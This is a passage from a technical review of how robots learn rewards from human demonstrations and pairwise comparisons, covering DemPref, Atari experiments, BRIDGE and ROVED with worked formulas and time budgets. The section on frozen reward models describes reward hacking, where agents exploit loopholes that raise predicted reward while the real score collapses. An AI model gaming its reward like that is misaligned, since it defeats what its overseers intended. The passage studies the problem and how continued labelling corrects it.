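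Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal". They add a constant $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices:

$$P(A\mid\omega)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

The formula for $B$ is the same with the clips swapped, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. With $\delta=1$ and two equally good clips, the probability of choosing each clip is 27%, and the probability of choosing "about equal" is 46%. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they had the "about equal" option.

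### How much one demonstration saved

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a target with a robot arm. They set the true reward weights, and a program gave the demonstrations and answered the comparison questions. They measured learning by the average cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

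One demonstration followed by 10 answers matched the true weights as well as 30 answers alone in driving, 35 in landing and 20 in reaching. The simulated answers followed the same kind of choice model that DemPref assumes, so a demonstration would probably save fewer questions with real people.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three demonstrations did better than one in landing and, for the first few questions, in driving, but worse in reaching. Palan and colleagues think this is because good demonstrations are harder to produce there. In the fork example, three demonstrations like the first would give "mostly speed" a posterior of 0.89 before any questions. It would then take 14 answers instead of five for "mostly clearance" to take the lead.

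A demonstration can also improve the questions. In a variant called iterated correction, the person ranks the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the top-ranked one is carried into the next question, so every question contains at least one reasonable option. The method helped most when the demonstration was poor. In driving, after a poor demonstration, 10 of these questions did as well as far more than 25 ordinary ones. After a good demonstration, they did as well as about 20.

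In the user study, 15 people each trained a real Fetch robot arm to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it separately with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions, and with inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations. They then watched the trained arm in rearranged scenes. Participants judged that the arm did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for training a robot in future ($p=0.0201$ for each).

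The arm trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the target. In several cases it had learned too large a penalty for going near the block, and in one test scene the block was closer than during training.

Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use ($p=0.297$), even though many struggled to steer the arm from a keyboard. They waited about 45 seconds for the computer to generate each question, or about 11 minutes in total. The study supports replacing some demonstrations with comparisons, but it had no group that used comparisons alone, so the evidence that the first demonstration helps comes from simulation.

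Bıyık and colleagues later changed how DemPref selects questions, and proved that under its assumptions demonstrations should come first.

### When the features leave something out

DemPref can learn only about features chosen in advance. Suppose the annotator cares how loudly the fork lands, but the features cover only speed and clearance. The annotator picks the quieter of two clips, in which the robot happens to pass closer to the glass. DemPref can fit this answer only by changing the weights on speed and clearance, so it may underestimate how much clearance matters.

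Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 500 simulated users. Each user had random weights on three features: the arm's distance from a bowl, its height above the table and its distance from a ball. Each user gave one demonstration and 10 answers. Mehta and Losey measured regret, which is how much less true reward the learned trajectory earned than the best possible one.

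When DemPref had all three features, it had lower regret than Mehta and Losey's own method, which trains neural networks without predefined features. When one feature was missing, DemPref got worse as it received more answers, and the neural networks ended with lower regret. More answers can't correct a model that can't represent the true reward, and they can make it more confident in a wrong reward.

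Mehta and Losey's method creates training comparisons from a single demonstration by pairing it with distorted copies. It makes each copy by smoothly bending the recorded path in random directions, and treats the original as the winner of each Bradley–Terry comparison. This assumes only that the demonstrated path is better than similar paths, not that it is the best possible path. Three networks learn from the same data, and an optimiser then finds the trajectory they score highest, without trial and error on the robot.

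Mehta and Losey also compared their method with a version of the neural-network method from Ibarz and colleagues. In simulation, both received six inputs made up of demonstrations and comparisons, and Mehta and Losey's method had lower regret. They attribute the difference to the small amount of data. Ibarz and colleagues gave their method thousands of comparisons, so six inputs are a severe test for it.

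In a study with 15 people, Mehta and Losey's method again had lower regret, but participants using it could also push the arm to correct its path, so the study does not isolate the benefit of combining demonstrations with comparisons.

### The Atari protocol, step by step

The method of Ibarz and colleagues dates from 2018. Its policy is a Q-network, which estimates the total future reward $Q(o,a)$ of each of 18 joystick actions and usually takes the highest. It therefore does not transfer directly to policies that output continuous action chunks, but it was an early large-scale test of a neural reward model combined with demonstrations. The procedure was as follows:

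1. An expert game tester plays between three and nine episodes of each game.
2. The Q-network trains on these episodes.
3. The resulting policy plays the game, and a program cuts random clips of 25 steps, about 1.7 seconds each, from its play.
4. An annotator compares 500 pairs of clips.
5. In some experiments, a program also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the winner. This adds 1,000 automatic labels.
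6. The reward model trains on all the labels.
7. The Q-network trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
8. The policy plays 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then compares new clips, and the reward model trains on all the labels collected so far. This step repeats 500 times.

The Q-network trains on the demonstrations twice because its value estimates need rewards. In step 2 the reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers, so the network learns mainly from a separate imitation loss. In its standard form, this loss is

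$$J_E=\max_a\big[Q(o,a)+m\,\mathbf{1}(a\neq a_E)\big]-Q(o,a_E)$$

where $a_E$ is the expert's action and $\mathbf{1}(a\neq a_E)$ is 1 for every other action and 0 for the expert's. Ibarz and colleagues set the margin $m$ to 1. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.4, the loss is 0.4. It reaches zero only when the expert's action leads by at least 1. This loss stays active throughout training, so the demonstrations keep influencing the policy long after step 2.

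Ibarz and colleagues also blacked out the on-screen score, because the reward model could otherwise have learned to predict rewards from the score instead of the gameplay.

### Results on nine games

Most of the experiments used a simulated annotator. The table gives average scores with 6,800 answers per game. The combined method includes the automatic labels. The last column gives scores for the same kind of agent trained on demonstrations and the true score.

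| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more answers | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
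| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

In the paper's main results, adding comparisons to demonstrations worked better than imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, although the abstract reports this for only seven games. In Private Eye, comparisons made the imitation policy much worse unless the automatic labels were included.

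Imitation was a weak baseline because it performs badly in most Atari games. The combined method beat the demonstrator's average only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, it got less than a tenth of the demonstrator's score.

Demonstrations were essential in games where points are hard to find. In Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained agent almost never scores, so nearly every pair of clips ties at zero and comparing them provides little information. Demonstrations take the agent to places where clips differ. They also helped in Q*bert, where agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than agents trained with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, improved scores significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed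 to reach a given score.

Demonstrations lowered the agent's score in Enduro, a racing game. The demonstrator averaged 641 points, while an agent trained on comparisons alone reached 1,600. An agent also trained on demonstrations reached only 1,200, and further comparisons no longer improved its score, because the imitation loss kept training it to copy a player worse than itself.

Comparisons also caused trouble because a clip that wins by 90 points gets the same label as one that wins by a single point. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the labels did not adequately show how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies, which was one reason the agent never learned to surface.

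Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to answer in place of the program. The results were similar in most games, better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, mistaken answers contributed to the worse result.

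### What happened when the labelling stopped

Ibarz and colleagues took the finished reward model from their best run of each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model was no longer changing during training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its predicted reward kept rising while its real score collapsed. This is reward hacking, behaviour that scores high on the reward model but is not what people wanted.

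The frozen reward model had learned from clips of another agent's play, and a new agent can easily behave in ways unlike those the annotators judged. Slightly mistimed rewards can also create loopholes. For example, if the model gives its reward just before a point is scored, an agent may be able to collect that reward repeatedly without ever scoring.

If labelling continues, the annotator sees clips of the agent exploiting the loophole and marks them as worse, so the reward model learns to give them lower scores. This also corrects the rewards for past play, because the program recalculates them whenever the agent learns from stored experience. In the main experiments, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped the feedback.

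The repair depends on the annotator seeing the loophole. The annotator labels about 50 comparisons per 100,000 steps at the start of training and about five, or ten clips, at the end. If the agent exploits a loophole a tenth of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of those ten clips shows it. If it does so a hundredth of the time, the chance is about 10%, so finding the problem takes about a million steps on average. This may be acceptable in a video game, but a robot that breaks a glass once in a hundred attempts could break many before an annotator saw it happen.

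### Deciding which steps deserve credit

An annotator who prefers one thirty-step clip to another does not say which steps made the difference. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that an ordinary reward model gave almost the same score to every step of a clip in a simulated box-closing task, although the true reward varied. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on each clip's total score, so it can be low even if the model has not identified the important steps.

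Their method, search-based preference weighting, uses demonstrations to guess which steps mattered. For each step $t$ of a clip, it finds the most similar observation and action in the demonstrations and measures the distance $d_t$ to them. The weights and the new score of the clip are

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{-d_s/\tau}},\qquad R=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(o_t,a_t)$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the closest matches. This weighted score replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry model. For a clip of three steps with distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and $\tau=0.5$, the weights are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. The first step therefore has about six times as much influence as the last. A very large $\tau$ makes all the weights equal.

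Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using a fixed dataset and one demonstration from a trained policy. With 100 comparisons, the method's average success rate was 62%, compared with 45% for an ordinary reward model. With 200 comparisons, the averages were 69% and 42%. The gains varied widely by task. The success rate for closing a box rose from 1.6% with the ordinary model to 46.8% with the new method, using 100 comparisons, while both methods succeeded at pulling a lever about 98% of the time.

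The ordinary reward model did not have the demonstration, so part of the gain may come from the extra information rather than from the weighting. Gao and colleagues report that their method also outperformed earlier methods that combined demonstrations and comparisons in most cases.

The weighting is likely to work best when the preferred clip contains a decisive success. Similarity to a demonstration is a poor guide to a step's importance when annotators mainly penalise errors, because an error probably looks unlike anything in the demonstrations and gets a low weight. If an annotator rejects a clip because the arm knocked over the glass, that mistake would count for 10% of the clip's score in the three-step example, instead of a third.

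### When a demonstration stops being the better example

The automatic labels in the Atari protocol assume that a demonstration is always better than a rollout (a run of the policy). They improved results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where early rollouts achieved little. They made no significant difference in most other games and worsened results in Breakout, where the demonstrator never tunneled through the wall to bounce the ball behind it, as good players do.

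Even a good demonstration contains bad clips. If a person takes thirty seconds to lay a fork and fumbles for four of them, about one in five randomly chosen two-second clips includes some of the fumbling. A clip of the policy moving smoothly could easily be better than one of these, but automatic labelling would still mark the person's clip as better.

The assumption that demonstrations are better than the agent's behaviour also becomes less accurate as the policy improves. In Pong, the demonstrator lost by an average of 8 points, while the trained agent won by 19. A label favouring the demonstration would have been reasonable early in training but usually wrong by the end. Ibarz and colleagues reduced this problem by generating automatic labels only from the earliest rollouts. The automatic labels made up two thirds of all labels at first and 13% by the end.

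Adversarial imitation applies a similar assumption throughout training. A discriminator network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's current behaviour, and the policy receives reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as demonstrated. In 2023, Taranovic and colleagues combined this with human comparisons by training one reward model on both a discriminator loss and a comparison loss. Gao and colleagues argue that the two losses can conflict and make training unstable. For example, if annotators prefer a rollout to the demonstrations, the comparison loss raises the rollout's score while the discriminator loss lowers it.

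Search-based preference weighting makes a weaker assumption. The annotator still decides which clip is better, and the demonstration affects only how much each step counts. A poor demonstration can give too much weight to the wrong steps, but it can't reverse the annotator's choice.

Some demonstrators have limits that more practice will not fix. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table while guiding a robot arm by hand. All of that person's demonstrations stop short, so labels that favour those demonstrations would teach the robot to stop short too. The same person can still recognise that a rollout reaching the far side is better.

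A simple way to check the automatic labels is to mix some pairs of demonstration and rollout clips into the annotator's questions without saying which is which. The Atari reward model allows for a 10% chance that an answer is random, so about 5% of answers favour the wrong clip even when the difference is obvious. At that rate, the annotator would prefer the rollout in two or three of 50 such pairs. If the annotator prefers it in ten, the automatic labels are wrong far more often than the reward model allows for, and it is time to stop adding them. Labels from the earliest rollouts can stay if a similar check shows they are still accurate.

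The imitation loss favours the demonstrator's actions even without automatic labels, so whether to keep it is a separate decision. When Ibarz and colleagues phased it out during training, scores rose in Enduro, where the demonstrator played poorly, but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still relied on the demonstrations for guidance.

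## Dividing limited human time between demonstrations and comparisons

A person teaching a robot can spend an hour demonstrating the task or comparing clips of the robot's behavior. The better choice depends on how long each demonstration or comparison takes and how much it improves the policy. Researchers rarely measure how long they take, and most of the evidence on improvement comes from experiments in which a program made the comparisons in place of people.

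### What a demonstration and an answer cost

Collecting a demonstration takes longer than the recording lasts, because the operator has to practise with the controls, discard failed attempts and reset the scene each time. Comparing two clips takes an annotator only seconds, but the clips have to be made first. In a video game, this requires only computing. On a real robot, it takes robot time, and someone usually has to reset the table between attempts and stay close enough to stop the arm.

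Few papers report how fast people answer comparison questions. Ibarz and colleagues report 750 labels an hour for 1.7-second clips, or 4.8 seconds per label. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, report 200 answers in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds each, but they answered the questions themselves. People who know less about the method would probably be slower.

Robot studies tend to report hours of recorded data instead of operators' working hours. The figures for π0, from 5 hours per task to 100 or more, count recorded data, so the operators presumably worked longer.

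Including the missing time can change which kind of feedback looks faster to collect. Suppose laying the fork takes thirty seconds, resetting the table takes thirty more, and the operator has to discard one demonstration in five. Each usable demonstration then takes 75 seconds. Suppose also that the annotator resets the table, watches the robot's attempts as they happen and needs five seconds per answer.

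| How the person spends the hour | Time per item | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Giving demonstrations | 75 s | 48 |
| Comparing two new attempts, one answer per pair | 125 s | 29 |
| Comparing ten pairs of short clips cut from two new attempts | 17 s | 212 |
| Comparing clips from existing recordings | 5 s | 720 |

Comparisons take longer to collect than demonstrations when each one requires recording two new attempts. They become quick to collect only when each recording is reused in many comparisons. The benefit of reuse is limited, because 20 recorded attempts form 190 pairs, but ranking all 20 takes only about 61 bits of information, so many of the 190 answers would follow from the others.

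Computing each question can also keep people waiting. The participants who waited 45 seconds for each DemPref question complained about the delay. In later experiments, Bıyık and colleagues instead searched a list of 500,000 candidate questions they had prepared in advance.

### A budget from the Atari experiments

Ibarz and colleagues recorded enough detail to compare the two kinds of feedback in hours. Their demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge contain 17,949 steps. At 15 steps a second, that is 20 minutes of play. At 750 labels an hour, 3,400 labels take about 4.5 hours and the full set of 6,800 takes about 9. The same conversion for five of the games gives:

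| Game | Demonstration time | Labels an annotator could give in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 12 min | 151 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 249 |
| Hero | 37 min | 457 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 584 |
| Q*bert | 84 min | 1,048 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, and 20 minutes of demonstrations helped more than nine hours of labelling. In Q*bert, agents trained with demonstrations and 1,133 labels outperformed those trained with the full set of labels alone, and the human work would take 2.9 hours instead of nine.

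A comparison across all nine games supports the same conclusion. Ibarz and colleagues scaled each game's scores so that 0 was a random policy's score and 1 was the best result by any method. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 answers, the agent's score in its worst game was higher than its median score across games with 6,800 answers and no demonstrations. The first combination takes about 5.2 hours of human time per game on average, and the second about 9.1. This roughly fits their estimate that demonstrations typically halve the human time needed to reach a given score.

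That estimate has several weaknesses. A program gave most of the answers, so the labeling hours were calculated from the number of labels rather than measured. The demonstration time includes only the recorded play of an expert game tester, not the practice it took to become an expert. The estimate also covers very different games, including Enduro, where demonstrations made performance worse.

Most of the benefit also came from the first few minutes of demonstration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a fifth of the demonstrations (four minutes of play) already helped, and half of them (ten minutes) worked about as well as the full set. The last ten minutes therefore added very little, and the tester could have used that time to give about 125 labels.

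When real people labelled the clips, they had to be available for much longer than they worked. They labelled a new batch about every six hours, after each set of roughly 12 of the 500 training rounds. A full run takes more than ten days and needs about 42 labelling sessions, averaging 12 minutes each. A researcher who can label between other tasks may not mind, but hiring someone to be available throughout the run could cost far more than nine hours' pay.

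### Why demonstrations usually come first

For DemPref, there is also a theoretical argument about the order. Bıyık and colleagues measure feedback by its mutual information with the reward weights $\omega$, written $I$, which is the number of bits by which the feedback is expected to reduce uncertainty about them. Let $D$ be the demonstrations, $q^*$ the answer to the best question chosen after seeing them, and $\tilde q$ the answer to the best question chosen without them. Then

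$$I(\omega;D)+I(\omega;q^*\mid D)\;\ge\;I(\omega;D)+I(\omega;\tilde q\mid D)=I(\omega;\tilde q,D)$$

The left side is the total information when the demonstrations come first, and the right side is the total when the question comes first. The demonstrations contribute the same amount in either order. A question chosen afterwards can target what they left uncertain, while one chosen beforehand may cover something they would have shown anyway. For example, asking whether speed matters adds little if the demonstrator then sweeps the fork quickly past the glass.

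The theorem assumes that the demonstrations are passive, meaning their content doesn't depend on the questions. An operator who watches the arm miss a grasp and then demonstrates how to recover is responding to what the robot did, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also assumes that DemPref's models of demonstrations and answers are correct. If a demonstration points towards the wrong reward, using it first can lead to worse questions.

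The proof also does not fully cover the algorithm. With one question, the inequality follows directly from choosing the best one. But DemPref chooses a series of questions one at a time, and the best next question does not always lead to the best series. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this way of maximising information has no theoretical guarantee.

They also tested the order on four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each. A program gave one ideal demonstration either before or after 15 questions. Giving it first consistently produced a more accurate reward, but the differences were small. Leaving out the demonstration did more harm than giving it late, especially when there were few questions.

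For methods that train a neural policy, a more practical reason to start with demonstrations is that the policy must do something worth comparing.

### How many comparisons a demonstration can replace

BRIDGE is an algorithm designed to show how the number of demonstrations affects later learning from comparisons. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations to rule out most policies before asking any questions. The algorithm works as follows:

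1. It clones the demonstrator's policy and estimates how the environment responds to each action.
2. It keeps only the policies whose trajectories would resemble the clone's. The radius of this set shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations.
3. It repeatedly picks two policies from the set, runs each once and asks which attempt was better. It favours pairs whose comparison would reduce the most uncertainty.
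4. It uses the answers to estimate the reward and discards policies that can no longer be the best.

Step 2 uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two policies produce every trajectory equally often and 1 if they have no trajectories in common. For example, a policy that passes the glass on the left half the time is 0.32 away from one that does so 90% of the time.

Macuglia and colleagues measure performance by regret. In each round, regret is the best policy's score minus the average score of the two policies compared. If the best policy scores 10 and the two under comparison score 8 and 6, the regret is 3. With high probability, the total over $T$ rounds satisfies

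$$R_T\le\tilde{\mathcal O}\left(\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{n}\Big)}+\frac{\sqrt T}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde{\mathcal O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The first term shrinks with more demonstrations because the remaining policies become more alike, so even a poor choice from the set can't be much worse than the best. In the second term, $\gamma_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest situation and action that the expert's behaviour includes at any given step, so $n\gamma_{\min}$ is the expected number of demonstrations that contain it. If the expert has to recover from a slipped fork in one attempt out of 50, ten demonstrations will probably not include a recovery.

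Setting the hidden constants to 1 gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. With $\gamma_{\min}=0.05$ and 100 comparisons, the bound is 29.6 for 10 demonstrations, 12.8 for 100 and 4.5 for 1,000. With 10 demonstrations, it would take about 750 comparisons to lower the bound on average regret per round to its value with 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons. Each of the 90 extra demonstrations would therefore replace about seven comparisons. The true ratio for a real task could be very different, because the constants are unknown and the formula is only an upper limit.

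The proof assumes that the number of states and actions is finite, that the reward is a weighted sum of known trajectory features, and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy, which is the most restrictive assumption when deciding how to divide time. Under this assumption, the bound falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate, because a policy that perfectly copies the demonstrator needs no comparisons. When the operator is slow or clumsy, more demonstrations only bring the policy closer to the operator's level, and the bound doesn't give the number of comparisons needed to do better.

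An experiment on a small grid world gives some idea of the effect of imperfect demonstrations. Macuglia and colleagues replaced a fraction of the demonstrated actions with random ones and measured the percentage of candidate policies that remained after step 2.

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
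| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

Forty accurate demonstrations narrowed the search more than did 1,000 noisy ones, in which a tenth of the actions were random. Increasing the number of noisy demonstrations from 80 to 1,000 made almost no difference. An operator with limited time might therefore do better to redo a clumsy demonstration than to keep it and move on, although human errors are rarely this random.

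The main experiments covered two small tasks with finite states and two simulated robots, a two-jointed arm and a four-legged walker. BRIDGE had 2, 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations for these tasks. In all four, its total regret was lower than that of cloning alone or comparisons alone. The demonstrations came from computed or trained policies, and the true reward determined the answer to every comparison.

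The robot version departs from the theory to keep the computation manageable. Its candidate policies are copies of the clone with random changes to the network's parameters, and it measures their distance from the clone by comparing average features. Even the baseline that learned only from comparisons searched among these copies, so it benefited indirectly from the demonstrations. The approach still worked, which is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't test the bound.

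### Which pairs to ask about

The simplest way to choose which clips to compare is to pick pairs at random. Active selection tries to choose more useful pairs. This is difficult because a question with a hard-to-predict answer is worth asking only if the difficulty comes from uncertainty about what the annotator wants, and answers are also hard to predict when the two clips are equally good.

In this example, two rewards for laying the fork are equally likely. One depends mostly on speed and the other mostly on clearance from the glass. The table lists three possible questions and, for each reward, the probability that the annotator picks the first clip.

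| Clips | If speed matters most | If clearance matters most | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Fast and close, or slow and wide | 95% | 5% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| Fast and wide, or slow and slightly wider | 95% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.14 bits |

Disagreement is the standard deviation of the predictions. With neural networks, the usual version trains several reward models and asks about the pairs on which they differ most. Volume removal looks for questions whose answers are equally likely overall. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of the first clip winning, its score is $1-\bar p^2-(1-\bar p)^2$. Information gain subtracts the annotator's own uncertainty:

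$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\tfrac12\big[H(p_1)+H(p_2)\big],\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predictions of the two candidate rewards. In the second row their average is 50%, so $H(\bar p)=1$. The annotator's choice would be 95% predictable under either reward, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.71 bits. In the first row the annotator would be guessing, so the gain is zero.

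Volume removal scores the first two questions equally and ranks the useless first one above the third. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this flaw is general, since showing the same trajectory twice always achieves the best possible score. Letting people answer "about equal" prevents that extreme case, but learning was still faster with information gain in all four simulated tasks.

In studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real Fetch arm, each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks ($p<0.005$). On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions ($p<0.05$). These studies show that information gain is better than volume removal, but they had no group with random questions, so they don't show how much time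 active selection saves over choosing questions at random.

Selecting queries by uncertainty looks less favourable when tested against random selection. Ibarz and colleagues tried choosing Atari clips by disagreement between reward models, which did no better than random choice and slowed training. Adikari and colleagues report only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs in their simulated robot tasks. Macuglia and colleagues tested three selection rules on their simulated robots. The rule that worked slightly better than the others compared the current best policy with a random one and did not use uncertainty.

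One likely reason for the mixed results is that active selection needs a good estimate of the learner's uncertainty. DemPref has only a few weights, with a probability distribution over them, and can generate new trajectories for its queries. A neural reward model has thousands of parameters or more. Several copies trained on the same answers can all make the same errors, and their queries are limited to existing clips. With a neural reward model, random pairs are a reasonable default unless an active method beats them on the task at hand.

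### Getting more from each answer

Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of answers a learner needs. PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021, combined two ideas that later methods use. Before asking any questions, the agent explores, earning a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This makes the first clips more varied than those of an untrained policy moving at random. Like the Atari method, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for stored experience as the reward model changes.

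In LEMUR, for example, the exploration reward is the logarithm of the distance to the $k$-th nearest state already visited. This works well in simulation, where a robot can explore without breaking anything. When a real robot works near something fragile, such as a wine glass, demonstrations are a safer way to get clips worth comparing.

#### Letting people explain

An annotator may prefer the slower of two clips because of noise, safety or clearance, but the choice doesn't reveal which. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) let people watch one trajectory and say how it should change, such as "move farther from the stove". Each comment conveys more than one bit and requires one robot attempt instead of two.

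The method has to learn what such phrases mean. It trains on pairs of trajectories $A$ and $B$, each with a phrase describing how $B$ differs from $A$. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, a language model turns the phrase into a list $\psi$ of the same length, and training minimises

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\psi\cdot(\phi_B-\phi_A)}}$$

The loss is small when the change from $A$ to $B$ points in the same direction as the phrase. If the numbers happened to stand for speed and clearance, "stay farther from the glass" would point towards higher clearance. The learner can then use a later user's request to infer which direction that user's reward favours.

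In user studies, participants rated learning from these phrases 23.9% higher than learning from comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. Choosing which trajectory to show by information gain rather than at random raised the ratings by a further 8.31%. The time saving is modest given how much more a sentence can convey than a comparison. Someone also has to describe the pairs of trajectories in the training set, so the method makes most sense when many users will teach the same robot.

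#### Letting a model answer the easy questions

ROVED, described in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), uses a model that matches images with text for most of the labelling. The model scores each frame of a clip by how well it matches a description of the task, such as "open the door", and the clip with the higher total is labelled as preferred. These labels are quick to produce but unreliable, and agents trained on the image-text scores alone had no meaningful success.

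ROVED therefore checks each label against the reward model's own prediction. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a probability $p$, their disagreement is $-\ln p$. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the disagreement is low, ROVED keeps the label. The limit changes during training, and is more lenient at first.
- If the disagreement exceeds 6.9, which means that $p$ is below one in a thousand, ROVED reverses the label.
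- In between, the pair becomes a candidate for a question to the oracle, the paper's term for a more reliable source of answers, which could be a person or a larger model.

The oracle's answers train the reward model and also adjust the image-text model, which improves the image-text model's later labels. Without that adjustment, success rates rose at first and then fell. Sending the oracle uncertain pairs worked better than sending it random ones, which is some evidence for active selection.

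Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight simulated tasks from Meta-World. The savings that they and others report have quite different baselines:

| Way of saving time | Reported saving | Compared with | Who or what answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations before comparisons (Ibarz and colleagues) | About half the human time | Comparisons alone | Mostly a program |
| ROVED on a new task | 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers | PEBBLE | An oracle in simulation |
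| ROVED after a related task | 75% to 90% fewer oracle answers | PEBBLE | An oracle in simulation |
| ROVED with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle | 50% fewer questions to Gemini | A method that asks Gemini for every label | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Spoken or written requests (Hirota and colleagues) | 11.3% better time-efficiency | Ordinary comparisons | People |

The 90% figure comes from a case in which ROVED needed 2,500 answers and PEBBLE needed 25,000. At the Atari labelling rate, that would reduce 33 hours of work to just over three. But the image-text model had already learned from oracle answers on a similar task, such as closing a window before opening one. The 2,500 answers cover only the second task. On a single new task, the largest reduction was 80%, for opening a drawer, and the reduction on most tasks was about half.

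PEBBLE also starts without demonstrations. A policy that can already open the drawer most of the time may need far fewer than 25,000 answers, so a machine labeller could save fewer of them. Ghosh and colleagues report no experiment with demonstrations or with human annotators, so it isn't clear how the savings from demonstrations and from a machine labeller would combine.

A machine labeller can also introduce errors that no person sees. ROVED sends a pair to the annotator only when the image-text model and the reward model disagree. Suppose the annotator cares how loudly the fork lands. Images don't record sound, so the reward model may learn from the machine's labels to ignore it. If it does, the two models agree and the pair never reaches the annotator. Having a person label a small random sample of the machine-labelled pairs would reveal such errors.

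Using a large vision-language model as the oracle replaces human time with computing. Gemini 1.5 Pro took about five seconds per question, nearly the same as the Atari annotators, while the smaller image-text model took less than a hundredth of a second. Gemini 1.5 is now old, and current models may label more accurately. For a task such as laying a table, a model's labels still need checking against the preferences of the person who will use the table.

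### Deciding what to collect next

Bıyık and colleagues give an exact rule for when to stop asking questions if the designer can set the minimum information gain that justifies the time each question takes. The learner stops when every question's gain is below its minimum. This is safe because, under their model, no series of further questions would gain enough to justify its time either. For example, if a five-second question must yield at least 0.1 bits, the learner would ask one that yields 0.14 bits and stop when the best one yields only 0.08.

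This requires a probability distribution over rewards, which a large neural network doesn't provide, and the rule weighs a question only against asking nothing. No study among those above directly tests when to switch between demonstrations and comparisons on a real robot. The following procedure relies on cheap checks first and a direct trial only if they don't settle the matter:

1. **Time both kinds of feedback.** Record ten demonstrations and 50 answers, and include resets, discarded attempts and the robot time needed to make the clips. The result may resemble the 48 demonstrations or 212 answers an hour in the fork example, or it may be very different.

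2. **Run the current policy about 20 times from varied starting positions.** If it almost always fails at the same point, demonstrate that part of the task, preferably starting from the positions in which the robot gets stuck. Comparing one failed grasp with another would teach it much less.

3. **Ask about 50 random pairs and look at the answers.** If most are ties or impossible to compare, the attempts are too similar, and demonstrations of other ways to do the task will help more.

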